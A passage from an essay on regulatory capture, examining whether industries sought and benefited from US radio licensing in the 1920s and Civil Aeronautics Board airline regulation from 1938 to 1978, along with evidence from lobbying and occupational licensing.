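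A policy that matches what an industry wants does not prove that the industry captured its regulator. The industry's interests may coincide with the public's, as Carpenter (2014) points out in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*. Officials may also help an industry through incompetence or short-sightedness, a possibility raised in The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*. Drafts, letters and dates can sometimes show which explanation is correct.

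### Novak's objection to the history

Novak (2014), in *A Revisionist History of Regulatory Capture*, disputes the usual story that Americans created regulatory commissions in good faith and scholars discovered after the Second World War that business had taken them over. He argues that this story rests on an outdated account of how American government developed, and that the discovery was not new. Earlier generations did not use the word "capture", but they knew that private interests could corrupt public institutions, and Progressive Era reformers designed much of their regulation to restrain corporate influence.

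If Novak is right, much early regulation came from people who feared corporations, not from firms that acquired it in Stigler's sense. This tells us more about who asked for regulation than about who gained from it, because reformers can see a danger clearly and still fail to prevent it. Moss and Carpenter, drawing on Novak's chapter, say that independent commissions reduced the corruption of legislatures and then became targets of the same interests.

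Wallach defends the older theorists because, even if their history was poor, their ideas helped persuade Congress and the agencies to remove controls on airlines, trucking and long-distance telephone calls. There is a consensus that the public benefited. This is good evidence that those controls had become costly, but it does not show that the industries created them.

### From asking to gaining

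An industry that asks for a rule does not always gain from it. A request shows only that a firm expected to do better under the rule than under the alternative it expected. The firm may have misjudged the rule, or the legislature may have passed a different one. An industry can support or oppose a rule and then gain or lose from it, and there is at least a plausible example of each of the four combinations.

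| | Industry gained | Industry lost |
|---|---|---|
| Industry asked | Airlines: regulators admitted no new major carrier from 1938 until at least 1971 | Railroads: some executives supported federal regulation in 1887; by 1970 its main beneficiaries were truckers |
| Industry opposed | Established drug companies: the laws of 1938 and 1962 made entry harder for newcomers | Carmakers: the 2014 rear-view camera rule had an expected cost of over $600 million a year |

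The classification of the railroads is the least certain. Historians disagree about how much the railroads wanted the 1887 law, and some describe their support as reluctant. The railroads also didn't lose from regulation at first. Peltzman, writing in the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, says that regulated prices had once produced rents, which paid for unprofitable services, and that those rents had disappeared from the railroads by 1970. A historian who looked only at the years up to 1920 might put the railroads in a different cell.

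The table also ignores disagreement among firms in the same industry. *Lobbying for Regulations* (Macedoni and Weinberger, 2024) models a rule that adds to firms' fixed costs, meaning costs that don't grow with sales. Every firm pays more, but some small firms close and the survivors pick up their customers. For a large enough firm, the new customers are worth more than the added cost. If the rule adds only to the cost of each unit sold, as a cigarette tax does, no firm in the model wants it.

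Macedoni and Weinberger illustrate this with the 2009 law that put tobacco under the Food and Drug Administration. The law required costly testing and reporting and restricted advertising. The industry was divided over it. Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, supported it, while smaller companies such as R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard fought it, and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Philip Morris had an obvious commercial motive, but the law could still have been good for public health, and the table doesn't show whether the public gained.

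### The requests that came to nothing

One example per cell shows that an outcome is possible, but not how common it is. The critics' list of precedents has the same weakness. Ten requests for regulation, each from a different industry, might have led to protection from competition. That would be 83 per cent of such requests if industries made twelve in all, but 5 per cent if they made two hundred. A list of those ten would be identical either way, because its author chose cases by their outcome and people don't write books about requests that a committee dropped.

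Even the right percentage would need something to compare it with. If 40 per cent of the rules that industries requested protected incumbents, and so did 40 per cent of the rules they fought, knowing that an industry had requested a rule would not help us predict whether the rule protected incumbents.

Nobody seems to have traced a large set of business requests from lobbying to protection, though several researchers have measured parts of that path. Macedoni and Weinberger trained software to sort more than 20,000 American lobbying reports by whether the firm wanted stricter rules. Firms at the 75th percentile of sales were 12 percentage points more likely to support stricter rules than firms at the 25th. The pattern was strongest in concentrated industries and where compliance costs were mainly fixed, and it remained after they accounted for other motives, such as reputation. The software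 misclassifies about one report in seven, but the larger limitation is that the study measures what firms wanted, not whether they got it. It also found that small firms closed more often where regulation increased, though Macedoni and Weinberger say this does not prove that the rules caused the closures.

Law and McLaughlin, in *Industry Size and Regulation*, compared American states and found no significant correlation between the number of regulatory restrictions on an industry and either its average firm size or the share of its workers in the largest firms. This is some evidence against the idea that a few big firms find it easiest to obtain regulation, but the count of restrictions includes both rules that firms wanted and rules they opposed.

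The nearest thing to a full count of who asks for regulation comes from occupational licensing. Some states require officials to review a proposal to regulate an occupation before the legislature acts on it. *Too Many Licenses?* (Sanchez, Smith Pohl and Knepper, 2022) collected 494 of these reviews from 15 states, covering 1985 to 2017. Occupational associations had started at least 83 per cent of them and consumer advocates 4 per cent. About 80 per cent of the reviews did not recommend a licence, and 54 per cent found no need for any new regulation.

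Of the 273 licences that reviewers declined to recommend, legislatures enacted 84 (31 per cent), on average eight years after the review, and never enacted the other 189. Some occupations had gone through as many as five reviews in one state. The 84 laws come closer to meeting the Carpenter and Moss standard than most allegations of capture do, because officials had applied a stated test of the public interest and the legislature acted against their conclusion, usually on a proposal that began with practitioners.

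The publisher, the Institute for Justice, campaigns against licensing and represents workers who challenge it in court, although the recommendations it counted came from state officials. States that review licences may also be more sceptical of them than other states, and Arizona's reviewers recommended a new licence in 61 per cent of cases while Colorado's did so in 8 per cent. The figures also don't show whether a licence took effect after it was enacted. In 2016 Georgia passed a law to license lactation consultants, against its reviewers' advice and after lobbying by a professional association, but a lawsuit had kept the licence from taking effect by the time of the report, so the association's members had not yet gained any protection from it.

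## Licensing a scarce resource: American radio, 1922 to 1928

In 1925 American radio stations asked the federal government for licences that it could refuse to newcomers, and in 1927 Congress agreed. The stations had a better reason than the drivers in the taxi town would have had, because so many were broadcasting that their signals drowned one another out.

### Interference and the 1912 Act

A radio station sends out a wave at a particular frequency, which engineers in the 1920s measured in kilocycles, or thousands of cycles a second. Many people identified stations by wavelength in metres instead. When two stations within range of a receiver use the same frequency, the listener hears both programmes. When their frequencies differ slightly, say by 2 kilocycles, the waves combine to produce a steady whistle. One official said in the first annual report of the Federal Radio Commission (1927)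 that a listener in 1926 might have thought he owned "a peanut roaster with assorted whistles". Congress had created the commission to deal with the problem.

Engineers wanted 10 kilocycles between adjacent channels and 50 between stations in the same city. Broadcasters had the band from 550 to 1,500 kilocycles, which holds 96 channels at 10-kilocycle spacing, and six of those were reserved for Canada. Stations far apart could share a channel, but their interference carried much further than their programmes. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, estimated in 1925 that a 5,000-watt station could reliably serve the simplest receivers in all weathers for only about 30 miles.

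Hoover's department issued licences under the Radio Act of 1912, which Congress had passed with wireless telegraphy in mind. The Act made it an offence to transmit without a licence but gave him no real power to refuse one. The Federal Judicial Center's *Early Radio in the Federal Courts* describes two rulings that left the licence little more than a form of registration. In 1923 an appeals court held in Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co. that Hoover had to license anyone who met the statute's requirements. In 1926 another federal court held in United States v. Zenith Radio Corp. that he could not add conditions of his own.

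### What the radio conferences asked for

Hoover held four annual conferences on radio between 1922 and 1925. The first had 13 members, listed in a Department of Commerce report (1922). Six were government officials. The rest were mostly engineers and professors, with a congressman and the president of the amateurs' league, and nobody represented a broadcasting station. The members advised that once stations occupied every frequency in a region, the department should grant no more licences there until it had cause to revoke one.

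So the idea of closing a full region to newcomers did not start with the stations' trade association. But engineers and companies were not clearly separate. Alfred Goldsmith, who attended as secretary of an engineers' institute, was by 1927 chairman of the board of consulting engineers at the National Broadcasting Company (NBC), the radio network.

By the fourth conference, in November 1925, broadcasting was a large business. About 500 people came, including station owners, makers of receivers, amateurs, listeners' associations and members of Congress. The Department of Commerce's *Proceedings of the Fourth National Radio Conference* (1926) record Hoover telling them that 578 stations were sharing 89 wavelengths and that over 175 applications for new licences were waiting. He argued that dividing each channel's hours among more stations would not help, because a good station now cost more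 than $150,000 to build and often $100,000 a year to run, and most of that cost was the same whether it broadcast one day a week or seven. He said that six good stations working full time would serve a town better than 18 each working a third of the time.

Hoover therefore wanted no more stations in crowded areas. But he warned the conference not to "freeze the present users of wave lengths permanently in their favored positions" regardless of their service, because that would give them a monopoly on something that belonged to the public. He wanted each community to have a large say in who used its channels.

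The National Association of Broadcasters, the stations' trade association, asked Congress to judge applicants by their fitness to serve and by "convenience and necessity", much the same test that airlines would later face. It also wanted "due consideration" for existing stations and the services they had established.

Several of the conference's committees went further. The committee on operating rules, whose members included David Sarnoff of the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) and men from General Electric and Westinghouse, recommended that the department license no new stations until closures had reduced the number of existing ones. The committee on interference urged Hoover to withhold licences until Congress acted. George Schubel, the director of a New York station, proposed that committees of station owners advise on licence applications, which would have let incumbents comment officially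 on their future rivals. The committee on operating rules advised against regional committees of any kind.

The licensing committee proposed five-year licences, with preference for the holder at renewal. It reasoned that if the government restricted the number of stations, each owner would gain "a right similar in value to a franchise" and should pay between $25 and $5,000 a year for it. An industry committee trying to capture a rent does not usually offer to pay for it, although $5,000 was little compared with the cost of running a large station.

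The 1922 conference had called radio a public utility, but the 1925 conference insisted that broadcasting stations were not utilities and that their owners should keep exclusive control of their rates. The stations would thus be protected from new competitors without having their prices regulated.

After the conference Hoover's department stopped issuing broadcasting licences, although the Intercity ruling suggested that it had no right to refuse them. Anyone who wanted to broadcast now had to buy an existing station. Moss and Fein (2003) report in *Radio Regulation Revisited* that such sales were common by the middle of the decade and that the department usually transferred the licence to the buyer. Commercial companies bought out some religious and educational stations. Unlike the Chicago Tribune newspaper, the Chicago Federation of Labor could not buy a station.

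### The breakdown of 1926

This arrangement lasted less than a year. The Zenith ruling, followed in July 1926 by an opinion from the Attorney General, made it clear that stations could ignore the department's choice of frequency, power and hours, and many did. Some moved to channels they liked better, even if other stations were already using them, and some raised their power five- or tenfold. About 250 new stations started.

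By March 1927 there were 732 stations on the 89 wavelengths. The Federal Radio Commission found 129 of them operating between the authorised channels, where each spoiled reception on the channels above and below as well as on its own frequency. Another 41 were on or overlapped the six channels the United States had promised to leave to Canada.

Some stations that lost listeners went to court. The Chicago Tribune's station had used a wavelength of 302.8 metres since December 1925 and had an audience of more than 500,000, according to Moultry's case summary, *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station, Inc*. In 1926 a rival station, Oak Leaves, moved to within 50 kilocycles of the Tribune's frequency. The Tribune argued that it had used the wavelength first, had spent money developing the station, and had taught the public where on the dial to find it, according to CaseBriefsCo's *Tribune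 Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station, Inc*. An Illinois judge agreed and ordered Oak Leaves to stay at least 50 kilocycles away.

The judge had treated the wavelength rather like vacant land that a settler could claim by farming it first. If other courts followed him, stations would own their frequencies by right of first use, and no regulator would need to assign them. In February 1927 the magazine Radio Broadcast (1927) reported that court decisions, some still to come, were upholding this kind of priority.

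Congress did not want anyone to own a frequency. In January 1926, well before the Oak Leaves ruling, Senator Robert Howell of Nebraska said he wanted his bill to bring any such claims to the surface "now, and not 25 years from now". At the end of the year, both houses passed a joint resolution rejecting private ownership of frequencies while they settled the differences between their bills. The Radio Act, which became law on 23 February 1927, gave the broadcasters only part of what the 1925 conference and the trade association had requested.

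| | Request in 1925 | Radio Act of 1927 |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants licences | Secretary of Commerce | A new commission with five members |
| Test for a licence | Trade association: convenience and necessity, with consideration for existing stations. Conference: benefit to the public | "Public interest, convenience, or necessity" |
| Longest term | Five years | Three years |
| Annual fee | $25 to $5,000 | None |
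| Monopoly | Forbidden | Forbidden, with a ban on owning radio and wire systems together |

The broadcasters got free licences and a test very close to the one they had proposed, but not the official or the longer term they had asked for. Under the Act, they could not claim to own a frequency.

### Who lost and who gained

The new commission could do little for newcomers. In April 1927 one of its members, Henry Bellows, told the League of Women Voters that the commission would tell several hundred applicants, "We are sorry, but we can see no present hope for you." By June 1928 it had still granted 32 construction permits for new stations, mostly in the South, which had fewer stations than other regions.

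The Federal Radio Commission believed that interference could not end until at least 400 of the 732 stations on the air had closed, but the Radio Act of 1927 gave it no power to buy them out. Its first plan made room for all 732 by moving nearly every station to a new frequency and making many of them share time.

In March 1928 Congress amended the Act to require an equal division of licences, channels, power and broadcasting time among five regions. The commission then had to thin out the Midwest, which had 206 of the country's roughly 700 stations. Its General Order 32 named 164 stations, 91 of them in the Midwest, and required each to prove that its continued operation would serve the public. The second annual report of the Federal Radio Commission (1928) gives the results:

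- 81 stations escaped any penalty;
- 12 had to reduce their power substantially;
- 4 went on probation;
- 5 survived by merging with other stations;
- 62 lost their licences.

Of those 62 stations, 32 had failed to defend themselves and 4 gave up voluntarily, so the commission removed only 26 by a decision on the evidence. Another 47 had already surrendered their licences for reasons of their own. The total of 109 closures was just over a quarter of the 400 that the commission had thought necessary. Incumbency in 1927 therefore protected stations well, even those whose service the commission had publicly doubted.

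General Order 40, issued in August 1928, mattered more because it determined how many people could hear each station. It set aside 40 "cleared" channels, eight for each region, which the commission would keep free of interference so that powerful stations could reach rural listeners. A station on a cleared channel could use 25,000 watts, and perhaps 50,000 as an experiment. Another 35 channels would normally carry two or three stations each, with no more than 1,000 watts, and the remaining 15 would serve stations in several regions at once. A small station could therefore keep its licence but lose much of its audience. Under the earlier order, the commission had cut two Chicago stations from 500 watts to 100. They went to court, where a judge upheld the Act and refused to suspend the cuts.

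The established companies did not simply dictate this plan. The broadcasters' association and two other trade associations had asked in April for as little change as the law allowed. A group of radio engineers had wanted 50 exclusive channels, and the commission admitted making concessions because so many stations already existed. Its chairman, Ira Robinson, voted against the plan, partly because he thought it gave certain stations too much power.

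Most of the best assignments went to commercial stations. Network affiliates received 21 of 24 clear-channel assignments, although that count cannot cover every station on the 40 channels. The Federal Radio Commission denied favouring stations because they belonged to a network. It said it considered a station's history, popularity, equipment and record of obeying the rules, and that many stations had joined a network only after receiving a good assignment. WEBC in Superior, Wisconsin, for example, joined a network soon after the commission quadrupled its power in June 1928 to give President Coolidge good reception at his summer home.

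The denial may well be true. Carpenter's imaginary laboratory approved heaters faster when they came from a manufacturer it already knew, and a commission that applied these criteria honestly would likewise have favoured old, rich stations over new, poor ones. In September 1928 the commission even tried to restrain the networks by requiring stations that broadcast the same programme on cleared channels to be at least 300 miles apart for most of the evening. Listeners protested so strongly that the commission postponed the order.

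Stations that existed to promote a cause did badly. Moss and Fein, who defend the law, accept that federal policy favoured commercial broadcasters over religious and ideological stations from the beginning. They quote a 1928 decision in which the commission said "there is not room in the broadcast band for every school of thought". Groups with a message would have to ask for time on other people's stations. By the end of 1938, 341 of the country's 660 commercial stations belonged to one of three national networks, according to the Federal Judicial Center. Network stations used 97 per cent of night-time broadcasting power.

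Listeners also gained something. The commission expected its 1928 plan to make "excellent" reception possible on 80 per cent of the channels. It was judging its own plan before the plan took effect, but almost any enforced plan would have improved on the reception of winter 1926.

### Mistake, bargain or fear of monopoly

The economist Ronald Coase thought Congress had made a mistake. In a 1959 article, which Moss and Fein summarise, he said he believed lawmakers had acted mainly to prevent interference. He argued that a shortage of frequencies was no reason for licensing, because almost everything of value is in short supply. A field can't be a wheat farm and a car park at the same time, and the usual solution is to let somebody own the field and sell it. Congress could have created similar rights to frequencies, and Coase thought the government should auction them.

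Coase's economics has held up better than his history. Lawmakers knew that stations could own and trade frequencies because they had seen it happen. At a hearing in January 1926, Senator James Couzens of Michigan questioned the Commerce Department's solicitor about its practice of transferring a licence to whoever bought the station. Couzens did not object to owners selling what was theirs, but he did not believe Congress was justified "in creating a franchise value for the privilege to broadcast".

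Thomas Hazlett, another economist, made this case against Coase in 1990. He argued that the Act was a bargain in which established broadcasters accepted a loose duty to serve the public and the government kept out new competitors in return. Politicians, in his account, gained influence over a powerful medium. Hazlett also suspected Hoover of letting the chaos of 1926 develop to force Congress to act, since Hoover neither appealed against the Zenith ruling nor tried to organise voluntary cooperation among the stations.

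The conference records give this theory real support. The trade association asked for a test that would protect existing stations, the Act contained a very similar one, and the commission spared most incumbents while turning away hundreds of applicants. This is better evidence of the industry's intent than most allegations of capture have. It does not show that the industry's request caused Congress to act, since officials and engineers had recommended much the same thing in 1922.

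Hazlett also has to explain why incumbents would have preferred licensing to the Oak Leaves ruling. Under that ruling an established station would have owned its channel, with no three-year limit and no duty to the public, and it could have used the courts to force the newcomers of 1926 off the air. He argues that a rule of first use would also have let new stations claim empty frequencies, whereas a regulator could keep those frequencies closed. The bargain therefore makes most sense if broadcasters expected the empty frequencies to become valuable soon, but in the mid-1920s most receivers could not tune outside the existing band.

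The timing also raises doubts about Hazlett's account, in which the Oak Leaves ruling alarmed Hoover's department and helped to produce the Act. Charlotte Twight, whose objection Moss and Fein report, pointed out that Congress had begun moving towards a law months before the ruling. Howell and Couzens were already attacking private claims to frequencies at the start of 1926.

Moss and Fein believe that lawmakers meant what they said and worried most about power over public opinion. Representative Ewin Davis called radio "the most potent political instrument of the future". Luther Johnson, a congressman from Texas, said that if a trust bought every newspaper in the country, other people could start new ones, but if it bought the broadcasting stations, "the public will be helpless to establish others". Newspapers also had political influence, but Moss and Fein argue that private ownership of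 frequencies seemed dangerous only because radio combined that influence with a fixed limit on the number of stations.

They compare frequencies with votes. A market would allocate votes to the people who valued them most, but hardly anyone would call the result democratic. Coase had asked which system would use frequencies most efficiently, but on this view Congress was concerned with who would control what Americans heard.

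The Act's ban on foreign ownership is good evidence for Moss and Fein. Excluding some possible buyers can only lower the price of a station, so it would have been strange for station owners to bargain for the ban. But Moss and Fein concede in a long note that fear of monopoly does not explain everything. Congress regulated every user of radio, including those who did not broadcast to the public and so had no power over public opinion. The government also declined to give broadcasters more frequencies, which would have allowed more voices on the air.

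Speeches are weak evidence of motive, and Moss and Fein admit that we may never know what the lawmakers wanted. The two later theories conflict less than they seem to, because Moss and Fein rely mostly on evidence from Congress, while the best evidence for Hazlett's theory comes from the trade association in 1925 and the commission after 1927. A senator could sincerely fear a radio monopoly and still vote for a law that the larger broadcasters had good reason to welcome. Johnson opposed the House bill because he thought it did too little to prevent monopoly.

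### The refusal to widen the band

The decision not to give broadcasters the frequencies from 1,500 to 2,000 kilocycles looks more like capture than any other, and Moss and Fein found it the hardest to explain. Those frequencies would have made room for 50 more channels, and the 732 stations of early 1927 would have averaged about five to a channel instead of eight. The 1925 conference had dismissed the likely reduction in interference as "relatively slight", which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

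The conference also had better arguments against widening the broadcast band. Amateurs were already using the higher frequencies, and the change would have made millions of receivers at least partly obsolete. In April 1927 the commission kept the band as it was, citing the inconvenience to listeners. It left the higher frequencies open for broadcasting experiments and was willing to assign them to stations that specifically asked.

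In the standard account, incumbent broadcasters opposed a wider band because it would bring more competition, and the Federal Radio Commission did as they wished. Moss and Lackow, in *Rethinking the Role of History in Law & Economics*, searched the record for evidence both for and against this account. They found that every major interest group, not only the broadcasters, publicly opposed widening the band in 1927, and that the broadcasters disagreed about it at the commission's hearings. The commission reported "united opposition" from the radio industry and its engineers, so its summary seems to have overstated the broadcasters' agreement.

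This seriously weakens the claim that the broadcasters captured the commission. If everyone who spoke for an organised interest gave the commission the same advice, it would probably have made the same decision without hearing from the broadcasters.

This agreement is much weaker evidence that the commission was right. The people with most to gain from 50 extra channels were those who would have started stations on them, and they had no trade association. The commission's list of prominent witnesses includes the broadcasters' association, several makers of receivers, General Electric, Westinghouse, the telephone company AT&T and the amateurs' league. The Chicago Federation of Labor and the American Civil Liberties Union also took part, so the hearings were not limited to the industry. But Stigler's theory predicts that future competitors will be missing from such hearings, and agreement among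 the groups that attended cannot show what those competitors would have said.

### Scarcity and ownership

Radio is a poor example of a government creating a shortage from nothing. The council in the taxi town made up its limit of ten, but radio interference is a physical constraint. Stations interfered with each other in the months after July 1926, when the law let everyone choose a frequency.

The number of channels was partly a matter of choice, however, because it depended on the width of the band and the gap between channels. At the 1927 hearings the commission considered reducing the gap from 10 kilocycles to 7, which would have made room for about 136 channels instead of 96 but increased interference between neighbouring channels. The number of stations also depended on power, because weak stations can share a channel at shorter distances than strong ones can. The commission cleared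 40 channels so that farmers could hear distant stations. There was a good case for this policy choice, but it left room for fewer small local stations.

Radio was also unusual in that leaving it unlicensed would probably not have opened it to everyone. Anyone can drive a taxi if a town stops licensing them, but if Congress had left radio to the courts, frequencies would probably have become private property, and newcomers would have had to buy an occupied channel to use it. It is uncertain whether the courts could have managed this, because Oak Leaves was a dispute between two stations in one city, while much of the interference in 1927 came from stations in different states, sometimes with several sharing a channel. The historian Hugh Aitken, quoted by Moss and Fein, thought the ruling could have determined the future of broadcasting if other courts had accepted it as a precedent, but Congress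 acted before this could be tested.

The two systems might not have looked very different to a station that had been on the air since 1922. The courts would have let it keep its channel because it was there first, and the commission usually let it keep a channel, though not always the same one, because of its record. In either case it paid the government nothing for the frequency. Newer stations were at greater risk under the courts, at least on the crowded channels, because they could not prove first use. The commission gave them channels in 1927 and let most of them stay on the air.

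An auction or a substantial fee would have given the public some of a channel's value. *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (Hazlett, 1998) lists proposals made from 1927 onwards to charge for licences, including one from the commission in 1929 and a bill that passed the House of Representatives in 1932. All of them failed. Congress did not allow auctions until 1993, and the first ones, mostly for mobile communications, had drawn more than $20 billion in bids by April 1996.

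Even then Congress exempted radio and television stations, and renewals of existing licences, from auctions. Stations that already had channels kept using them free of charge. Hazlett attributes the long resistance to auctions partly to regulators' interest in influencing what broadcasters put on the air. Moss and Fein take the exemption as a sign that Congress still regarded broadcasting as politically special.

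## Licensing entry to a market: the Civil Aeronautics Board

Between 1938 and 1978, the federal government decided which airlines could fly between which American cities and what they could charge. It did this even though air routes never had radio's problem of interference, since two airlines can fly between the same cities without ruining each other's service. The large airlines wanted this system, mainly because of how the government had been paying them.

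### The airmail contracts

American airlines grew in the 1920s on mail contracts, which indirectly subsidized the industry until passengers could support it. *Airlines and Air Mail* (Van der Linden, 2002) describes how Walter Folger Brown, President Hoover's postmaster general, used the contracts to build a national network run by a few well-financed companies. As the law allowed, Brown extended their routes by thousands of miles without inviting other bids. Small passenger airlines such as Braniff got no mail to carry.

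A mail contract was therefore much like a licence, except that its value depended on whoever ran the Post Office. Around the end of 1933 Paul Henderson, a vice president of United Air Lines, proposed a more secure system, in which the government would issue certificates of convenience and necessity to all interstate airlines. Each certificate would run "exclusively to the holder" as long as the airline met certain requirements. He hoped this would control competition and keep politics out of decisions about routes.

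In February 1934, after Senate hearings into Brown's dealings, President Franklin Roosevelt cancelled every domestic airmail contract. United lost contracts it had won by competitive bidding before Brown took office. Army pilots took over in one of the worst winters in decades, and twelve died within a few weeks. That spring the Post Office returned the mail to private airlines through new bidding. Most routes went back to the companies that had flown them, but the winning bids averaged about 40 per cent below the old rates.

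The small airlines changed their view of competition as they got closer to a contract. Braniff had complained that Brown's experience requirement kept newcomers out of the bidding. In 1934 its lawyer asked senators to exclude airlines with less than six months' experience, arguing that established operators deserved some preference over "an organized paper company". Braniff soon won United's old route from Chicago to Dallas.

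United's president, William Patterson, asked the same senators for an independent aviation agency that could award certificates. Congress instead gave control of mail rates to the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads, and kept competitive bidding for mail contracts. The new law covered only airlines that carried mail. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, the other airlines grew quickly in the 1930s by cutting fares. An established airline could lose mail contracts to lower bidders and passengers to rivals that needed no permission to fly the same routes.

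### Who wanted the 1938 Act

The scheduled airlines soon left a trade body dominated by aircraft manufacturers and formed their own, the Air Transport Association, as Time's *Transport* reported. Edgar Gorrell, its president from January 1936, argued for modest regulation to spare airlines the booms and busts of the railroads, according to From Balloons to Drones, a website on the history of air power. Michael Levine says in *Does Airline Regulation Benefit the Consumer*, a 1976 lecture, that the airlines lobbied for a couple of years and that a lawyer for the association drafted the legislation. Levine, a law professor and former attorney at the Civil Aeronautics Board, was by then a leading critic of the Board.

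The trade press was enthusiastic too. When both houses of Congress passed their bills in May 1938, the magazine now called Aviation Week (1938) counted the month among the industry's major turning points.

In 1935 a Federal Aviation Commission also advised Congress to regulate all airlines much as it regulated railroads. The official concern was that airlines earned too little to buy larger and safer aircraft. Roosevelt promised his support at a White House meeting in January 1938, according to the encyclopedia entry *Civil Aeronautics Act (1938)*.

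Senator Pat McCarran of Nevada, who managed the bill in the Senate, explained how the licensing would work in a speech that *Revisionism Revised* (Levine, 1981) reprints. If somebody wanted to start a second airline between Chicago and Salt Lake City, where United already flew, the regulator would hold hearings. If it found too little traffic for two airlines, it would refuse the license because otherwise, McCarran said, "both lines will fail". He denied that this would freeze the industry or create monopolies, but he also wanted the airlines that had pioneered the routes to get the best of "the break".

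### What an applicant had to prove

The *Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938* gave a federal regulator three main economic powers, which passed to the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1940. The regulator issued the certificates that airlines needed for their routes, though airlines already in business received theirs almost automatically. It could reject fares for being too low as well as too high, and airlines had to publish their fares and charge exactly those. It could also approve agreements between airlines that would normally have broken the antitrust laws.

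An applicant for a new route had to show that it was "fit, willing, and able" to provide the service, which is close to the standard for safety certification. It also had to show that the public convenience and necessity required the service. An airline with excellent pilots, new aircraft and plenty of money could fail this second test because another airline was already flying the route.

Anyone with an interest in the outcome could object, which always included the airline already on the route. That airline could argue that a newcomer would take its passengers without attracting new ones. The board then had to hold a formal hearing with witnesses and evidence, which might take years. Courts also required the board to hear competing applications for a route together if there was room for only one of them. In *E. Air Lines, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Bd* (1959), the Second Circuit, a federal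 appeals court, traced this rule to a case about radio stations. The rule protected applicants from losing a route before the board had heard them, but it also meant that an airline that spotted a promising route might have to compete with several others for it, and could lose.

Passengers had much less influence. When the board decided to end discounted youth fares, students and their parents sent letters and petitions about fairness and education. These had little effect because the board based its decisions on evidence submitted through formal proceedings. The discounts had ended by 1974.

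The board could also refuse an application by never hearing it, as Levine describes in his lecture. In 1966 World Airways, a charter company, applied to fly between the Los Angeles and New York areas for $79. The board gave the application low priority because the route already had air service, although nobody offered a fare close to that. The board also dismissed any application that had gone unheard for three years, and World's lapsed under this rule. World later applied again at $89, when the regular fare was $174. Levine, who was working at the board when World first applied, had calculated with a colleague that World would earn 30 to 40 per cent on its investment even with a quarter to a third of its seats empty.

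### Forty years without a new trunk airline

Trunk airlines were those with certificates to fly the major interstate routes. There were 16 in 1938, according to FindLaw (1998), and mergers had reduced the number to ten by 1978. *Airline Deregulation*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, reports that 79 airlines had applied for trunk certificates since 1950 and that the board had never granted one to a new domestic airline. Over the board's lifetime, air travel grew more than 240-fold, measured in miles flown by paying passengers.

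A shortage of traffic does not easily explain this record. McCarran had described a regulator that would admit a second airline once there were enough passengers for two. The board did allow more competition on many routes, but it gave the new rights to airlines that already had certificates. For several years in the early 1970s it stopped doing even this and declined to hear nearly all applications for new routes, though it never formally announced a freeze.

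The board was more willing to admit airlines outside the main routes, and the Heritage Foundation counts 86 new airlines since 1938. In 1944, according to the economist Eads, the board began what it called an "experiment" in service to smaller and more isolated communities. This created a class of local airlines whose certificates kept them off the main routes. Airlines with small aircraft needed no certificate, and by the 1970s "small" meant no more than 30 seats.

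The companies most likely to become real rivals had the hardest time. After the Second World War, many former military pilots started cheap airlines without regular schedules, and the board barred them from adopting regular ones. The president of one such company, United States Overseas Airlines (1960), told a House subcommittee that in 14 years its part of the industry had not had "one single day" of operating authority free from the uncertainty of court appeals and board proceedings.

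### Flights inside California and Texas

The board had no power over airlines that flew entirely within one state. California and Texas were big enough to have busy routes within their borders, so critics could compare the fares of somewhat freer airlines there with those the board regulated. Levine did this for California in a 1965 law journal article, and the economist William Jordan did so at greater length in a 1970 book. In 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings that brought the figures to national attention.

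*Competition in the Airlines* (Kennedy, Casey and colleagues, 1977) is a round table with three airline presidents and a former chairman of the board. It discusses several of these fares, and Levine's lecture gives another.

| Route | Fare under the board | Fare on an airline flying only within the state |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles to San Francisco, 1976 | $44 | $22.50 |
| Dallas to San Antonio, 1977 | $41 | $25, or $15 at evenings and weekends |
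| Miami to Orlando, 1977 | $36 | $18 |

Kennedy also compared fares in different parts of the country. The 456-mile flight from San Diego to San Francisco cost $32, or 7 cents a mile, while the 399-mile flight from Boston to Washington cost $56, or 14 cents a mile.

The airlines said such comparisons were unfair because the Northeast had worse weather and more crowded airports than California, which raise an airline's costs. This is a reasonable objection to comparing Boston with San Diego, but not to comparing the fares in the table, where both airlines flew between the same cities in the same weather.

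Albert Casey, the president of American Airlines, pointed out that the local airlines served no food, while American spent about $4 a passenger on it. That would account for only a quarter of the $16 difference in daytime fares between Dallas and San Antonio.

A better objection was that these were unusually busy routes, on which an airline could fill large aircraft. Edwin Colodny, the president of Allegheny Airlines, said that only 32 routes in the country had more than 1,000 passengers a day. Lamar Muse, the president of Southwest Airlines, replied that critics had said the same about Southwest's first routes in Texas. Southwest had then started flying to the Rio Grande Valley, where few people had flown before, and low fares raised the number of passengers from 123,000 in 1974 to 500,000 in 1976. But this was one region of a fast-growing state, and Muse had an incentive to choose a successful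 example.

Pacific Southwest Airlines, which flew within California, put 158 seats in its Boeing 727s and filled 60 per cent of them, according to Kennedy. American put 121 seats in the same aircraft and filled 55 per cent. On average, then, a Pacific Southwest flight carried about 95 passengers and an American flight about 67. If the two flights cost the same to operate, Pacific Southwest's cost per passenger was 30 per cent lower. This explains a large part of the gap in fares without any difference in weather, wages or fuel prices.

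Jordan estimated that interstate fares in 1965 would have been 32 to 47 per cent lower without the board. Reason (1973), a libertarian magazine, said this estimate rested on a rather limited set of routes. In *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, Jordan (1975) expressed much the same finding as a percentage of the unregulated fare, writing that regulated fares were as much as 50 to 100 per cent higher. To get a more general answer, the economist Theodore Keeler built a model of airline costs, tested it on the California routes and applied it to 30 major routes across the country. The GAO, Congress's auditor, examined Keeler's method in 1977 and found it generally valid. At the round table Kennedy said that estimates of the possible savings for passengers ran from $1 billion to $3.5 billion a year, a wide range that suggests the true figure was uncertain.

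A state commission supervised flights within Texas, though critics often called them unregulated. Muse said the commission resembled the federal board in many respects, except that its members "let us run our airline". High fares may therefore have resulted less from the existence of a licensing agency than from how the federal board used its powers. Colodny defended the 1938 Act on similar grounds, saying that nothing was basically wrong with the statute and that the problem was its administration.

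### Why the airlines weren't rich

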